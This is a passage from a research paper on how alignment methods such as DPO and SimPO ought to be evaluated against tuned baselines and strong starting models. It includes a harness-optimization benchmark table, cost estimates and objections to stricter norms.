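Some recent papers already follow parts of this protocol. Liao and colleagues tuned each baseline and reported results side by side for two weak and two strong starting models. Pang and colleagues also tested a stronger starting model, but reported it in a later section on additional experiments. Their main results cover only the weaker models, so a reader who looks only at the main table sees the method's lead where the starting models are weakest.

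Evaluation practice varies even more. Hochlehnert and colleagues list how the developers of 21 reasoning models had tested them on AIME 2024. Some developers generated one answer per question and others generated 64, and they used different software, temperatures and length limits. Hochlehnert and colleagues released a standard evaluation setup along with their prompts and outputs. Li also released a shared codebase with fixed settings and statistical tests. Researchers can add a new method to it by writing only the loss function, although each method would still need its own search for settings.

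A benchmark can also fix the starting point for everyone. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, did this in a neighboring field, where AI models try to improve an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a language model. Every competitor begins with the same harness, whose score the organizers measured three times, and the final test questions stay hidden. The reported gain is the share of the remaining headroom that the competitor captures. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores before and after, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

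$$g = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The organizers also repeated the competition on two tasks with other starting harnesses. The table shows the gain for each starting harness, averaged over 45 runs.

| Task | Starting score | Share of headroom captured | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant questions) | 0.0 | 31.0% | 31.0 |
| | 47.5 | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| | 59.6 | 2.3% | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.0 | 30.9% | 30.9 |
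| | 24.1 | 13.2% | 10.0 |
| | 38.0 | 1.9% | 1.2 |

Stronger starting harnesses led to smaller gains, even as a share of headroom. Among starts that scored above zero, the gain in log-odds also fell, from about 0.34 to 0.04 on GAIA and from 0.49 to 0.05 on Terminal-Bench. So changing the scale does not make the gains equal here. The top competitor on Terminal-Bench also changed with the starting harness, but the average gain from the strongest start was so small that first place there may be due to luck.

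This is evidence about editing code, not about training a model's weights. Still, it suggests to benchmark designers that giving all competitors the same starting point makes them comparable but doesn't show how they would do from a better one. Ursekar and colleagues chose simple harnesses for their main ranking, which leaves plenty of room to improve but favors competitors that are good at fixing obvious problems.

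### Objections to stricter norms

Cost is the most obvious objection, especially for university groups. Lucic and colleagues' GAN comparison took almost seven GPU-years, and few teams could do that for every paper, but testing a single new method takes much less compute. Two starting models, three trained methods (SFT, DPO and the new one) and nine settings for each come to 54 runs. Two more seeds at the best settings add 12. Qu and colleagues' preference runs on 8B models took less than two hours on four processors, so 66 such runs would take at most about 530 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is around $1,600, plus the cost of generating and judging answers. Li's roughly 240 runs on smaller models took only about 235 GPU-hours in total.

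Sharing baselines would reduce the work further. Armstrong and colleagues set up a public database of search results so that researchers could compare new systems with earlier ones. An error in one shared score can spread, as it did in metric learning. But Lin (2018) describes how language-processing papers reproduced the same table of earlier results and added a row, which made it hard to hide a weak comparison. In search research, by contrast, authors still chose convenient baselines almost ten years after the original survey. Sharing checkpoints and outputs as well as scores would keep most of the benefit and let others correct mistakes.

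A group that can test only one starting model can still publish a useful result if it limits its claim to that kind of model. Judging by Kharazmi and colleagues' results, adding more weak models isn't a good substitute for adding a strong one.

The most convenient strong models are company chat models, but a small gain over one is also hard to interpret because part of its training is undisclosed. Researchers can instead start from a model with an open training pipeline. Geng and colleagues, for example, also tried SimPO on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, whose training data is public. After trying several learning rates, dataset sizes and loss settings, they got an average gain of 5.2 points from SimPO, about a point less than from DPO.

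However, that checkpoint isn't ideal as a strong starting model for chat research, because its AlpacaEval 2 win rate is only about two points higher than Gorbatovski and colleagues' UltraChat version of the same pretrained model. Tülu's DPO checkpoint is much stronger, but it has already had a round of preference training. Until someone releases an open SFT model with strong chat scores, the best option is probably to report results from both an open checkpoint and a company's checkpoint.

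The most serious objection is that helping weak models can be valuable in itself. Armstrong and colleagues argued that even a significant improvement over a poor baseline shouldn't be enough for publication, but applying that rule strictly to alignment research would exclude some useful work. A team building a model for a language with little training data may have no strong SFT model to start from, and would benefit from a method that fixes a weak model's faults cheaply. A weak model can also be the right choice for an experiment on how a method works, because its faults are easy to see. Kharazmi and colleagues themselves cite a theoretical argument that the strongest system isn't always the best comparison.

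The simple baselines are still just as important. If a better prompt or a little more SFT fixes the same faults with fewer resources, the team with the weak model should use that instead. The most useful thing a paper on such a method can report is how its gain and the resources it needs compare with those of the simple alternatives, on the kind of model the method is meant to help.
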